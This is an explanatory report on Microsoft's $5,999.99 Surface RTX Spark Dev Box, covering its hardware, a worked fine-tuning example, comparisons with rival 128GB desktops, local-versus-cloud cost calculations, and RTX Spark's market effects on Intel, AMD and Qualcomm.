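The Surface RTX Spark Dev Box is Microsoft's small desktop computer for people who write AI software. Developers can use it to run, adapt and test AI models at their desks before moving the work to a data center or customers' PCs. It costs $5,999.99, which is $100 more than a Surface Laptop Ultra with the full chip and the same 128GB of memory, although the laptop includes a screen, keyboard and battery.

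### The machine

Microsoft announced the Dev Box at Build on June 2, 2026 (*Building the next generation of devices for developers*, 2026). It contains the full N1X. In an interview republished on longform.social, Microsoft suggested that the 128GB version would be the only one, and Andrew Hill, who runs the Surface business, said that ordinary consumers could buy it too.

Microsoft's *Introducing Surface RTX Spark Dev Box* lists two USB-C ports, one USB-A port, HDMI, Ethernet and a headphone jack. The aluminum case has 1,000 air vents, a reference to the advertised 1,000 teraflops, and doubles as a heatsink. Wccftech described the machine as passively cooled, but Microsoft's description of the case does not establish whether it has a fan.

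The June announcement left out the price, storage capacity, size and weight. It promised that models of more than 120 billion parameters would run at "interactive speeds", but gave no figures for tokens per second or training time.

The price followed on October 7, and Campbell (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box costs an eye-watering $6,000* that the machine would ship in November. Microsoft sells it only in the United States and only on its own website. On November 21 the site still offered it as a preorder, so it is unclear whether the first buyers have received theirs.

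Microsoft gives the Dev Box a "100W thermal envelope". Pureinfotech's *Surface RTX Spark Dev Box brings Microsoft’s AI PC vision* predicts that this will let it sustain heavier work than RTX Spark laptops can, since Nvidia rates the laptop chip at 45 to 80 watts. But Nvidia rates the desktop chip at 140 watts, and Sohail gives a figure of 110 watts for the Surface Laptop Ultra. If Microsoft's 100 watts covers the whole computer, the chip gets less. The limit should hardly affect how fast a model generates text, but it matters for training, one of the main uses Microsoft advertises.

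### Windows with Linux inside

Most AI research software appears first on Linux. The Dev Box runs Windows 11 Pro and comes with WSL 2, which runs Linux in a small virtual machine. Microsoft sets up WSL 2 so that Linux programs can use the graphics hardware through CUDA. A developer can train a model in Linux and test it in a Windows program without restarting the computer.

Windows and Linux share the 128GB of memory. By default, WSL lets Linux use up to half of a PC's memory, so a developer with a large dataset may have to raise that limit.

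Microsoft also installs Visual Studio Code, GitHub Copilot, Git, Python and Node.js. It changes some settings too, such as turning on Do Not Disturb and removing the Widgets panel.

Copilot can send some coding requests to models on the machine instead of the cloud. Microsoft says this can offload "up to 20%" of the work.

### One job from download to deployment

Take a company that sells a Windows program for booking repairs. It wants an agent that reads customers' messages and drafts replies in the company's style, and it has 5,500 old messages with good replies, at about 1,000 tokens each. With Microsoft's tools, the job could go like this:

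1. The developer chooses an open model with 27 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Advancing Windows for AI development* (2025) names several catalogs of ready-to-use models, including Ollama and Nvidia's NIMs, which are models packaged with the software that runs them.
2. The developer sets 500 messages aside and checks how well the unchanged model answers them.
3. The other 5,000 messages become training examples. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small, specialized set of data. This can happen in WSL or through AI Toolkit, an extension for Visual Studio Code.
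4. The new model answers the 500 test messages. If the replies are no better, the developer changes the examples and trains again.
5. AI Toolkit converts the model to a smaller format, and Windows ML, Microsoft's software for running models inside Windows programs, connects it to the booking program.
6. The developer puts the agent in an MXC container and sends it hostile messages, such as one asking for the full customer list.
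7. The company deploys the model through Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI, or installs it on customers' PCs.

The third step uses the large memory most fully. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter, and a common method needs about 16 bytes for each: the parameter itself, a more precise copy, and several numbers used to calculate the next adjustment.

27 billion parameters × 16 bytes ≈ 432GB

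That is more than three times what the Dev Box has. Windows leaves about 120GB free, which limits this method to models of around 7 billion parameters.

Developers can avoid the problem with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on for each table of numbers in the model. A table of 5,120 by 5,120 has about 26 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to it as the product of two thin tables, here 16 numbers wide:

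2 × 16 × 5,120 ≈ 164,000 numbers, or 0.6 percent of the original

At that rate, the add-ons for the whole model would have about 170 million parameters. They would need about 3GB of memory during training, on top of 54GB for the original model at 16 bits. The total fits in the Dev Box with room for intermediate results, but not on a graphics card with 24GB or 32GB. Developers with such a card can store the original model at four bits, which loses some precision.

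Training time is harder to predict. LoRA takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token: two to run the model, two to repeat part of that run to save memory, and two to pass the errors back through the model.

27 billion × 6 × 5 million tokens ≈ 810,000 trillion calculations

If the chip runs at about 42 trillion calculations per second, a third of its 16-bit peak, one pass through the examples takes about five and a half hours, so the developer could start it in the evening and test the result the next morning. A model of 120 billion parameters would not fit in memory at 16 bits.

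### What carries over to a data center

The finished add-on is about 340MB. If the data center already has the original model, the developer uploads only the add-on file. Python code that uses PyTorch usually needs few changes, because PyTorch and CUDA also run on Nvidia's data center chips.

Two differences between the Dev Box and data center servers can still create extra work. The Linux inside the Dev Box is an Arm version. Nvidia's Grace servers also use Arm processors, but many other servers with Nvidia graphics chips use Intel or AMD processors, so developers have to build a second version of any compiled program for those. The data center versions of Blackwell also have some tensor core instructions that the smaller chips lack, so programmers cannot use a Dev Box or a DGX Spark to test low-level code written for those instructions.

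Windows ML works with chips from AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so the same program can run on most new Windows PCs. But few of those PCs can hold a model with 27 billion parameters, so the company might have to fine-tune a much smaller one for its customers.

### The other desktops

The Dev Box is the most expensive of the 128GB machines below. The prices for the DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo are June figures from Engadget's *Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box will handle tougher AI workloads*. The Mac Studio figures are for the 2025 models at their launch prices, which predate the worst of the memory shortage and may make Apple's machines look cheaper than they are now.

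| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Operating system | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128GB | About 300 GB/s | Windows, with Linux in WSL | $5,999.99 |
| DGX Spark | 128GB | 273 GB/s | Linux | $3,999 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | 128GB | 256 GB/s | Windows or Linux | $3,999 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M4 Max | 128GB | 546 GB/s | macOS | $3,499 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 256GB | 819 GB/s | macOS | $5,599 |
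| DGX Station for Windows | About 750GB | About 7,000 GB/s for a third of it | Windows | Tens of thousands of dollars for similar Linux machines |

The DGX Spark is the better choice for someone whose work will end up on Linux servers. It has nearly the same chip for $2,000 less, and its ConnectX-7 card can link it to a second DGX Spark. Together, the two cost about $2,000 more than one Dev Box and have twice the memory.

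AMD's Ryzen AI Halo suits developers who need ordinary x86 programs and drivers and can do without CUDA. It runs Windows without Prism, so an old hardware driver or an unusual testing tool is much more likely to work. A Linux program built on it will also run on an Intel or AMD server without a rebuild.

Apple's Mac Studio is strongest at generating text with large models because of its high memory bandwidth. The M3 Ultra version could hold models too large for the other small desktops, and it cost less than the Dev Box. The Mac Studio is also the obvious choice for writing Mac or iPhone software. It doesn't run CUDA, so it is poorly suited to preparing training code for Nvidia servers.

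The DGX Station for Windows has a GB300 chip, which is related to those in Nvidia's data center servers, so it can run the low-level code that the smaller machines can't. A research group could share one to fine-tune models too large for a Dev Box, but few individual developers could justify the cost.

The Dev Box is therefore for a fairly narrow group of people who want a desktop for building Windows software around models that need CUDA and a lot of memory. Companies that already manage their PCs through Intune and Entra can add it to the same system, which is harder with a DGX Spark.

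### Why pay for Windows?

The preinstalled setup is a weak reason to buy the Dev Box, because Microsoft offers much of it for free. Microsoft's *What's new for developers* describes open-source configuration files that set up a fresh copy of Windows "in minutes". According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Zenith*, these files use WinGet, the Windows package manager, to install tools such as Visual Studio Code, GitHub Copilot and WSL.

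The setup also isn't exclusive to Nvidia's chip. In September, Microsoft's *Announcing Project Zenith* (2026) introduced a ready-to-code version of Windows for PCs with at least 64GB of unified memory and 250 GB/s of bandwidth. It went first to the Ryzen AI Halo, which barely meets the bandwidth requirement. By October 7, *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event* (Chiappetta and Killian, 2026) was also using the Project Zenith name for RTX Spark systems.

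In *Microsoft Announces Project Zenith for Windows Developers*, Thurrott doubts that developers want any of this, because setting up Windows takes an hour or two at most, every developer prefers different settings, and many will spend time undoing Microsoft's choices. Thurrott tried the free configuration, found it "maddening" and had to wipe the PC. Microsoft says developers can change whatever they like and are starting from a better default. Even if that is true, the configuration only saves the buyer of a $6,000 computer an afternoon of setup.

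A more serious objection is that a developer who works mainly in WSL pays $2,000 more than for a DGX Spark and gets Linux in a virtual machine, with Windows taking some of the memory. The developer could instead buy a DGX Spark and a basic Windows laptop. With Microsoft's $1,299.99 Surface Laptop, both would cost about $5,300 in total at the June price, $700 less than the Dev Box.

Whether a DGX Spark and a cheap laptop are enough depends on where the model will run. If the repair company's model runs on a server, they work well, with the laptop running the booking program and sending requests to the DGX Spark over the network. If the model has to run on customers' own Windows PCs with Nvidia graphics, the developer needs to test the Windows driver, Windows ML and the agent's container together, which can't be done on a DGX Spark. MXC also works on Linux, but each operating system enforces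 MXC's rules differently, so a test on Linux doesn't prove that the agent is confined on Windows.

Even then, the developer has other options. A model small enough for most customers' PCs also fits in an ordinary desktop with a GeForce card, which costs less and runs x86 programs directly. For larger models, the Surface Laptop Ultra has the same memory and costs $100 less. The main reason to choose the Dev Box over the laptop is its cooling, which Microsoft designed for long training runs. Independent training tests of the two would show whether the cooling is worth giving up the screen.

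## Is it worth running AI on a PC instead of in the cloud?

For most people, running AI on an RTX Spark machine does not save money. Open models that fit in 128GB of memory are so cheap to use in the cloud that the extra memory would take almost three years of nonstop work to pay for itself. Privacy and a bill that doesn't rise with an agent's workload are better reasons to run a model locally.

### The case for "unmetered intelligence"

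Satya Nadella opened Microsoft's Build conference in June with Windows. According to *Windows is back on the Microsoft menu* (Warren, 2026), he updated Bill Gates's goal of a computer on every desk and in every home to "unmetered intelligence on every desk and in every home". Unmetered means nobody charges per token.

Per-token pricing matters more for agents than for chatbots because a person types a few questions a day, while an agent can read and write tokens around the clock. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella predicted that unmetered intelligence would be the main attraction of a Windows machine for companies. They would buy the PC once and spread its cost over several years instead of facing rising cloud bills. He cited a Build demonstration in which eight agents analyzed logs continuously at no charge per token.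 The interview also touched on how much companies dislike bills that can rise suddenly, so they may value a fixed cost even if it isn't lower.

Huang was blunter, saying of AI in general that "if you can run it locally, it's free". In the Nvidia blog post *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, Walker (2026) claims only that running tasks on local models avoids cloud charges "for those tasks", and that code and files stay on the PC if the PC processes them. A local model also works without an internet connection, for example on a plane.

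Microsoft and Nvidia both have business reasons to promote running AI on PCs. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft's data centers were short of capacity and that it was turning some customers away, so any work that moves to customers' PCs would help. Nvidia gains more CUDA users, and a student or programmer who learns CUDA on a laptop is more likely to want Nvidia's chips in a data center later.

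### The case for the cloud

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery and interviewed Nadella, made the most detailed argument against the chip. His article *The Nvidia AI PC, Project Solara, Microsoft AI* argues that Nvidia and Microsoft designed it for an earlier stage of AI. The project began about three years before Build, when AI mostly meant chatbots. Models that reason at length came next, and they need more memory for context and more bandwidth to generate their tokens. Agents followed, and they also need a fast CPU because they run many ordinary programs. Thompson's ideal PC for agents would therefore have a strong CPU and run the model in the cloud. RTX Spark instead devotes much of its silicon to graphics hardware that is weaker than a data center's, and Thompson thought the chip suited "a chatbot circa 2023".

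In tests since then, reviewers found the chip's single-core speed weak, which supports part of Thompson's argument. But newer mixture-of-experts models use only 3 to 5 billion parameters per token, so they need much less bandwidth than the argument implies.

Thompson suspected that Nadella privately agreed, because Nadella showed little enthusiasm when talking about Windows in the Build keynote. Thompson was more interested in the keynote's section on Project Solara, a platform for small devices that connect to agents in the cloud. When Thompson called local AI a "side quest" in the interview, Nadella objected that a billion Windows users could have it.

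Another argument for the cloud is that it leaves less hardware idle. A data center can share each chip among many people, while a laptop usually serves one. If its owner uses a model to write for an hour a day, the hardware for that job sits idle 96 percent of the time. Hellard expected that people who don't develop AI would not strain the Surface Laptop Ultra much.

Huang suggests giving the PC work while its owner is away, for example by texting it instructions over WhatsApp. This makes better use of the machine if the owner has enough useful work for it.

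### What happened to the Copilot+ PCs

Microsoft had already tried to use local AI to sell PCs. In 2024 it introduced the Copilot+ PC, a label for laptops with at least 16GB of memory and an NPU that could do 40 trillion operations per second. Microsoft promised features including image generation, live speech translation and Recall, a searchable record of what had been on the screen. Recall reached the public about ten months late.

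Buyers seem to have cared little about local AI, though the evidence here is the judgment of people who follow Microsoft rather than sales figures. On the first day of Build, Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote that Microsoft had been trying and "largely failing" to get customers excited about local AI, even though it could cut their cloud costs. A PCMag article quoted in APH Networks' *At Build 2026, Microsoft Sent a Clear Message* (2026) noted that Microsoft did not mention the Copilot+ brand at the conference.

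The Copilot+ PCs are also an imperfect guide to demand for RTX Spark. With 16GB of memory, they could run only small models, so nobody could have used one to avoid a large cloud bill. But their AI features came with Windows. TWiT's *Local AI on RTX Spark* (2026) explains that the new machines have few AI features switched on, and that owners have to choose a model, the software to run it, and an assistant program. Developers will manage this easily, but many of the people who ignored Recall will not bother.

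Microsoft is still working on AI for smaller machines. At Build, it also used the phrase "unmetered intelligence" for two of its own small models, Aion 1.0 Instruct and Aion 1.0 Plan, and said it would bring Windows' AI functions to more Windows 11 PCs.

### How far local models lag behind

Open models that fit in 128GB of memory have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracked the best one that could run on a MacBook Pro with that much memory. The best model's score on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 20 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 10.

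By August the gap between local and cloud models looked small. Qwen3.8 27B fits in a laptop with 32GB of memory. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) pointed out that the model tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cloud model, and scored one point below an open model with 1.7 trillion parameters.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, and the gap is wide again. The firm says the current version combines nine tests, which cover areas such as office work, programming and scientific research. On November 20, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 20 for Inkling 2 Mini, an open model from Thinking Machines. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a score of 65 that month for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best public cloud model.

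Inkling 2 Mini is a fair choice for this comparison. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which estimates general ability from all its tests. The table's figures come from two of the firm's lists, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* (early December) and *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* (late November).

| Open model | Parameters | In use per token | Progress Index | Cloud price per million tokens |
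|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4 35B A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 300 | $0.05 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 5.4 billion | 300 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 284 | $0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 122B A10B | 125 billion | 10 billion | 261 | $0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 240 | $0.16 |

The two best models are also the smallest, and at four-bit precision either would fit in a machine with 32GB of memory. The 120-billion-parameter models in Nvidia's advertising are therefore no longer a strong reason to buy 128GB. The larger memory still lets an owner run the small models at full 16-bit precision, keep a longer context or load several models at once.

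The strongest open models are too large to run on an RTX Spark PC. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent Hy4 lead Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Willison noted that Kimi K3, the model before K3.1, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It would take 1,400GB of memory at four bits per parameter.

Some large models fit in memory if they are compressed enough, but they may then lose their advantage over smaller ones. *Does the code compile?* (Ivanov, 2026) gave five models the same six programming tasks, five times each, on a 128GB machine with the GB10 and scored the results with automatic tests. DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to about two bits per parameter, passed 25 of 30 attempts. Qwen3.8 27B passed 28 and usually took less than half as long. A difference of three in 30 attempts could be chance, but the larger model showed no sign of being better.

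A local model handled nearly all of Ivanov's tasks, but they were short and well defined. Long jobs are harder. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives results for a cloud version of a small Qwen model from February 2026. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business, it finished with $463, compared with $16,843 for the best model. Small models have improved since February, but an owner who wants an agent to work unsupervised for days should still expect much better results from a cloud model.

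### The break-even sum

The fairest cost comparison uses the same model in both places. A Surface Laptop Ultra with 128GB costs $2,200 more than one with the same chip and 32GB, and the cloud price of gpt-oss-120b is $0.16 per million tokens:

$2,200 ÷ $0.16 per million tokens ≈ 13.8 billion tokens

The cloud price is an average over tokens that the model reads and tokens that it writes. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 4B* describes a mix of three read for each one written, and the sum below assumes the same mix. It also assumes that the laptop reads 1,500 tokens per second and writes 50, roughly what the DGX Spark results suggest:

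3 ÷ 1,500 + 1 ÷ 50 = 0.022 seconds for four tokens, or about 180 tokens per second

13.8 billion tokens ÷ 180 per second ≈ 29 months, day and night

Electricity adds to this. If the whole laptop draws 100 watts and power costs $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, a month of nonstop work costs $13. The same work in the cloud would cost about $76, so the owner saves $63 a month:

$2,200 ÷ $63 per month ≈ 35 months

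At the 39 tokens per second that Ivanov measured for this model, the answer would be 46 months. Huang's "free" is wrong but not absurd, because once someone owns the machine, each million tokens costs about 3 cents in electricity, compared with 16 cents in the cloud. The cloud is faster, though, at 190 tokens per second for one user.

The time needed to recover the $2,200 depends heavily on the model. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores higher than gpt-oss-120b and is cheaper in the cloud, but it uses more than twice as many parameters per token, so it runs more slowly on a PC. If the laptop writes 30 tokens per second and reads 1,000, the payback takes almost ten years with Nemotron. With Qwen3.5 122B A10B at similar speeds, it takes a year, because the cloud price is six times as high. But someone paying that price could save money more simply by switching to Nemotron in the cloud.

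Nadella described an agent for the food company Land O'Lakes that got the same result from a model with 5 billion parameters as from one with 500 billion. Switching to a much smaller model can cut a bill sharply, but the company can also rent that model in the cloud, so the saving doesn't depend on using a PC.

### Who might still want it

The table repeats the gpt-oss-120b calculation for different amounts of use. The last row assumes that running eight requests at once triples the laptop's writing speed, as it did for Qwen3.8 27B in StorageReview's test. A mixture-of-experts model would probably gain less, because different requests use different experts.

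| Use | Tokens per month | Saving per month | Time to recover $2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who uses 100,000 tokens a day | 3 million | $0.40 | More than 400 years |
| One agent, 8 hours a day, 22 days a month | 115 million | $15 | 12 years |
| One agent, day and night | 478 million | $63 | 35 months |
| Eight agents, day and night | Up to 1.2 billion | Up to $181 | 12 months or more |

The cloud is almost free for light users. Even if they asked ten times as many questions, running AI on a PC would not save them enough in their lifetime to cover the price of the memory.

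Heavy users of agents can recover the money, but only if several agents have useful work at all hours, and few people want to carry a laptop that runs constantly. A separate desktop suits this work better but costs more. In late November, Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) put the price of RTX Spark desktops at $5,999.99 and up. Someone who buys one only to run a single agent would need about eight years to recover the price. The cheapest machine with AMD's chip costs $2,500 less.

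**People who aren't allowed to send data out.** A law firm or clinic that bans cloud services has no cloud bill to cut, so it has to compare the PC with its own server or with not using AI. If a model saves two hours a month for an employee who costs $60 an hour, the extra memory pays for itself in a year and a half. Such a buyer may not need that memory, because Qwen4 35B A3B fits in 32GB. Any agent the buyer runs would still need limits such as OpenShell's.

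### Facts and forecasts

Much of the argument is about things people can measure. Cloud prices and test scores are public, though both change within weeks. Someone could also test Thompson's claim about processors by timing an agent at work to see whether it waits longer for the processor or for the model. The answer may depend on whether the model runs on the PC or in the cloud, because a faster cloud model leaves the PC's processor with a larger share of the total time.

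Demand for local AI is harder to predict. Nadella's billion users and Thompson's view that the AI that matters will stay in the cloud are both forecasts. Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, expects the PC to do much of the work and send harder jobs to the cloud. This seems the most likely outcome, since it lets owners keep private files on their PCs and still use the best models.

Better open models would make a PC more useful, but not necessarily better value than the cloud, because cloud companies can offer the same models. In April, Artificial Analysis found that some small open models had caught up with the best reasoning models from less than a year earlier. If that continues, an RTX Spark machine bought today may be able to do work in late 2027 that now requires a leading cloud model.

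Cloud prices could rise or fall. If the price of gpt-oss-120b halved, the savings from running the agent day and night would take more than seven years to cover the cost of the memory, instead of three, because the electricity would cost the same. If the price doubled, it would take about 16 months. Nadella's argument for companies therefore depends partly on cloud AI staying expensive, but competition among the companies that host open models has so far made it very cheap.

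## What has Nvidia's entry meant for Intel and AMD?

RTX Spark has had no visible effect on Intel's or AMD's sales so far, because the latest counts of PC and processor shipments end in September 2026 and the first laptops with the chip reached buyers on October 16. Both companies' shares fell on the day Nvidia announced it. Intel's position is more complicated because Nvidia owns some of its shares.

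### Who makes the processors in PCs

Intel was already losing market share to AMD quickly before Nvidia had sold any RTX Spark chips. *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Intel supplied 69.7 percent of the x86 processors for PCs and AMD supplied 30.3 percent, a record for AMD and 6.4 percentage points more than a year earlier. In laptops, AMD's share rose 8.4 points to 28.9 percent. The figures come from Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor shipments and counts only Intel and AMD in its main figures.

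Arm processors come on top of that. heise online's *Processors* gives Mercury's estimate for the end of 2025, when x86 chips made up 86.7 percent of PC processors and Arm chips 13.3 percent. Most of the Arm chips were in Macs and in Chromebooks, the simple laptops that run Google's operating system. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026), analysts at the research firm IDC, put Apple at 9.9 percent of all PCs shipped in the second quarter of 2026. Combining these figures gives a rough picture of the whole market:

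| Company | Estimated share of PC processors |
|---|---|
| Intel | 60% |
| AMD | 26% |
| Apple | 10% |
| Qualcomm, MediaTek and others | 3% |

The estimate combines figures from different quarters and different counts, so the shares could be off by a point or two. Qualcomm accounts for only part of the share in the last row. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Joins the Windows on Arm Ecosystem* (2026) puts AI laptops with Windows on Arm at 1.2 percent of the laptop market in 2025, when Qualcomm was the only supplier.

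Apple is much stronger in laptops than in PCs as a whole. TrendForce puts its share of laptops at about 17 percent, and TechSpot reports an estimate that it had about 20 percent of laptop processors, level with AMD at the time. This matters for Nvidia because Apple already sells expensive laptops with shared memory to the video editors, designers and programmers the RTX Spark makers want to reach.

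Most Windows laptops cost much less than RTX Spark machines. An analyst quoted by longform.social said that AI PCs with Intel, AMD or Qualcomm chips typically cost less than $1,500, while the cheapest RTX Spark machine costs $2,599.

### A shrinking market

Nvidia entered the market during a slump. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reported that third-quarter PC shipments fell 20.1 percent from a year earlier. IT之家's *IDC报告2026Q3全球PC出货量* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, gives the total as 62.7 million. HP's shipments fell 30.9 percent, Dell's 25 percent and Lenovo's 22.6 percent. PC makers and shops had stocked up early in the year, before memory prices rose further, and were still selling those machines.

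Apple's shipments fell by only 11.3 percent, but they include the $599 MacBook Neo, so the total is weak evidence that expensive computers are holding up better than cheap ones.

Processor shipments fell less than PC shipments. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) puts shipments of x86 processors for PCs at 60.8 million. Intel regained some of its lost share in the same quarter. HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel 5,1 százalékpontot nyert az asztali processzorok piacán* (2026) reports that AMD's share of desktop processors fell from 35 percent to 29.9 percent. Mercury thought that Intel had probably moved chips from laptops to desktops as laptop demand weakened. AMD also depends more on people who build gaming PCs, who could not get enough graphics cards. AMD set another record in laptops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for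 the first time since 2025*.

None of these changes has much to do with RTX Spark, and the next figures will be hard to interpret too. Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, said that Intel's and AMD's results pointed to a fall of more than 20 percent in PC processor sales in the fourth quarter (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*). That drop would hide any sales that either company lost to Nvidia.

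### What happened to the share prices

Investors treated the announcement on June 1 as bad news for all three existing suppliers of Windows processors. The table's premarket figures come from a Reuters item in Stockopedia's *Intel, AMD and Qualcomm slip after Nvidia launches new AI PC chip*, and the full-day figures come from *Nvidia’s RTX Spark Sends Rivals Reeling as PC Ambitions Come into Focus* (2026).

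| Company | Before the market opened | Full day |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | +1.8% | +6.3% |
| Intel | −4.4% | −4.7%, to $109.33 |
| AMD | About −4% | Down, no figure given |
| Qualcomm | About −8% | −8.8% |
| Arm | No figure given | +16% |
| Microsoft | +3.1% | No figure given |
| Apple | About −1% | No figure given |

Fortune (2026) had AMD down more than 3 percent in early trading.

Qualcomm's large fall makes sense, because it had been the only maker of chips for Windows on Arm until Nvidia's entry. Arm gains if either company succeeds, since it earns royalties on chips that use its designs.

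Nvidia's own rise is much too large to be due to a PC chip. Cherney and Lee of Reuters described Nvidia as a $5 trillion company, so a 6.3 percent rise added about $300 billion to its value. Intel's whole PC business brings in about $32 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. Huang had also spent much of the keynote on Vera, a server processor for AI agents, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX among its first users. A recovery in software stocks that day also helped Microsoft's shares.

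The June share price falls are also weak evidence of how Intel did over the rest of the year. In November, HardverFokusz.hu attributed a later fall in Intel's shares to the company's weak sales forecast.

### Nvidia's stake in Intel

In September 2025, less than nine months before it announced a competing chip, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. It paid $23.28 a share and completed the purchase that December. The two companies also agreed to develop products together. Intel would build x86 PC chips that combine its processor cores with Nvidia RTX graphics, as well as x86 data center processors designed to Nvidia's requirements.

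The investment has done very well. If Nvidia has kept all its shares, they were worth more than four times the purchase price at the end of June 1, even after that day's fall:

$5 billion ÷ $23.28 per share ≈ 215 million shares

215 million shares × $109.33 ≈ $23.5 billion

Intel's fall that day cost Nvidia about $1.2 billion on paper.

The joint PC chip is less far along. The companies gave no release date when they announced it, and Panther Lake, the laptop processor Intel was making in growing numbers in autumn 2026, uses Intel's own graphics. Huang mentioned the N1 in the webcast about the Intel deal and said Nvidia would continue its work on Arm, so Intel knew from the start that its partner would also be a competitor.

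Nvidia has good reasons to do both. An x86 chip with RTX graphics would run old drivers and games such as Call of Duty without waiting for an Arm version, so it would suit gamers and companies that RTX Spark currently serves badly. With RTX Spark, Nvidia sells the whole chip and can decide how much memory it supports and when to release a successor. Nvidia has to share the income from RTX Spark with MediaTek and TSMC, but it would supply only the graphics for the joint x86 chip.

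The benefits to Intel are less clear. Nvidia's graphics could make Intel laptops more attractive to people who need CUDA, and might keep some of them from moving to Arm. But Intel would depend on a rival for one of the main selling points of its best laptop chips, and those chips would probably compete with RTX Spark for the same thin, powerful laptops. It isn't clear from the agreement alone which product would get Nvidia's newest graphics first.

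### How Intel and AMD responded

Intel's and AMD's leaders talked mostly about weak PC demand and strong server demand when they presented their results. Intel's PC division had revenue of $8.1 billion in the third quarter, 5 percent less than a year earlier. Intel's chief financial officer, Dave Zinsner, expected the PC slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027, according to Jon Peddie Research. AMD said it couldn't meet all the demand for its chips.

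Intel and AMD had much better news about servers. Intel's data center revenue grew by 59 percent in the second quarter. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in August that sales of its Instinct chips, which compete with Nvidia's data center graphics chips, could exceed $30 billion in 2027. When Martin asked Intel about its lowest x86 share in 31 years, a spokesperson pointed to the data center growth, progress in the PC business and long-term supply agreements.

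Intel seems to be working harder to keep its customers, though the pressure came from AMD. An executive at an American company that builds systems with Intel and AMD chips told Martin that Intel's sales teams had become more active after a period when AMD had been more attentive. The executive imagined them thinking, "We can't go to sleep on that stuff."

AMD already had the closest x86 equivalent to RTX Spark, the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (Strix Halo), which also offers up to 128GB of shared memory. In the third quarter, AMD expanded the range of systems with a newer series, the Ryzen AI Max Pro 400. AMD uses "Pro" for chips with extra security and management functions for companies, which suggests it wants to sell this type of machine to business buyers before Nvidia does.

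Tom's Hardware (2026) considered AMD's Strix Halo as hard to sell to gamers as RTX Spark because both cost so much, but noted that Strix Halo avoids Arm's problems with games. CUDA remains Nvidia's clearest advantage over AMD's chip.

Intel had no direct equivalent to RTX Spark with as much graphics hardware and memory. Its other new laptop chip at Computex, Wildcat Lake, is used in an 8GB version of Dell's XPS 13 that competes with the MacBook Neo. Tom's Hardware saw the show as split between basic laptops like this and Nvidia's expensive ones, and so far found the basic ones more interesting. Far more people can afford a basic laptop, so defending that end of the market may matter more to Intel for now than responding quickly to RTX Spark.

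### Qualcomm's two years alone

Qualcomm's experience shows how hard it is to sell Windows on Arm, even with a good chip. According to TrendForce, the first Snapdragon X Elite laptops had exceptional battery life and were about as fast as similar x86 machines. Microsoft also gave them its new Copilot functions before Intel and AMD laptops got them. Almost two years later, software support was reasonable, but the share of Windows on Arm had not seen sustained growth.

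Cherney and Lee noted that Huang's case for agents on the PC echoed remarks by Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon. Nvidia can also offer CUDA, which Qualcomm lacked, and much stronger graphics, but its laptops cost more than most Snapdragon machines.

Nvidia and Qualcomm may end up competing less than the share prices suggested. Qualcomm was preparing the Snapdragon C, a cheap laptop chip for the opposite end of the market from Nvidia's. It also hired a senior Lenovo executive to run its PC, phone and AI device businesses.

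### From the top of the market downward

Optimists about RTX Spark expect Nvidia to win sales of the most profitable laptops first, then use smaller chips to reach cheaper ones. Powerful Windows laptops usually contain a GeForce graphics chip and an expensive Intel or AMD processor. When a buyer chooses RTX Spark, Intel or AMD loses that processor sale, and Nvidia sells the whole SoC instead of only a GeForce chip.

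Nvidia's roadmap of PC chips up to 2030 suggests it plans to stay in the PC market. Tech Times' *NVIDIA RTX Spark Brings Blackwell AI To Windows Laptops This Fall* (2026) cites CNBC, which described the chip as part of Huang's attempt to own every layer of AI computing, from the data center to the laptop.

TrendForce's June 4 forecast gives this view the most support. It expects AI laptops with Windows on Arm to grow from 1.2 percent of all laptops in 2025 to 3.2 percent in 2026 and 11.5 percent in 2029. Including Macs and Chromebooks, Arm's share of all laptops would reach 34.2 percent in 2029. TrendForce expects Intel and AMD's long duopoly in Windows laptops to gradually become a market with several suppliers.

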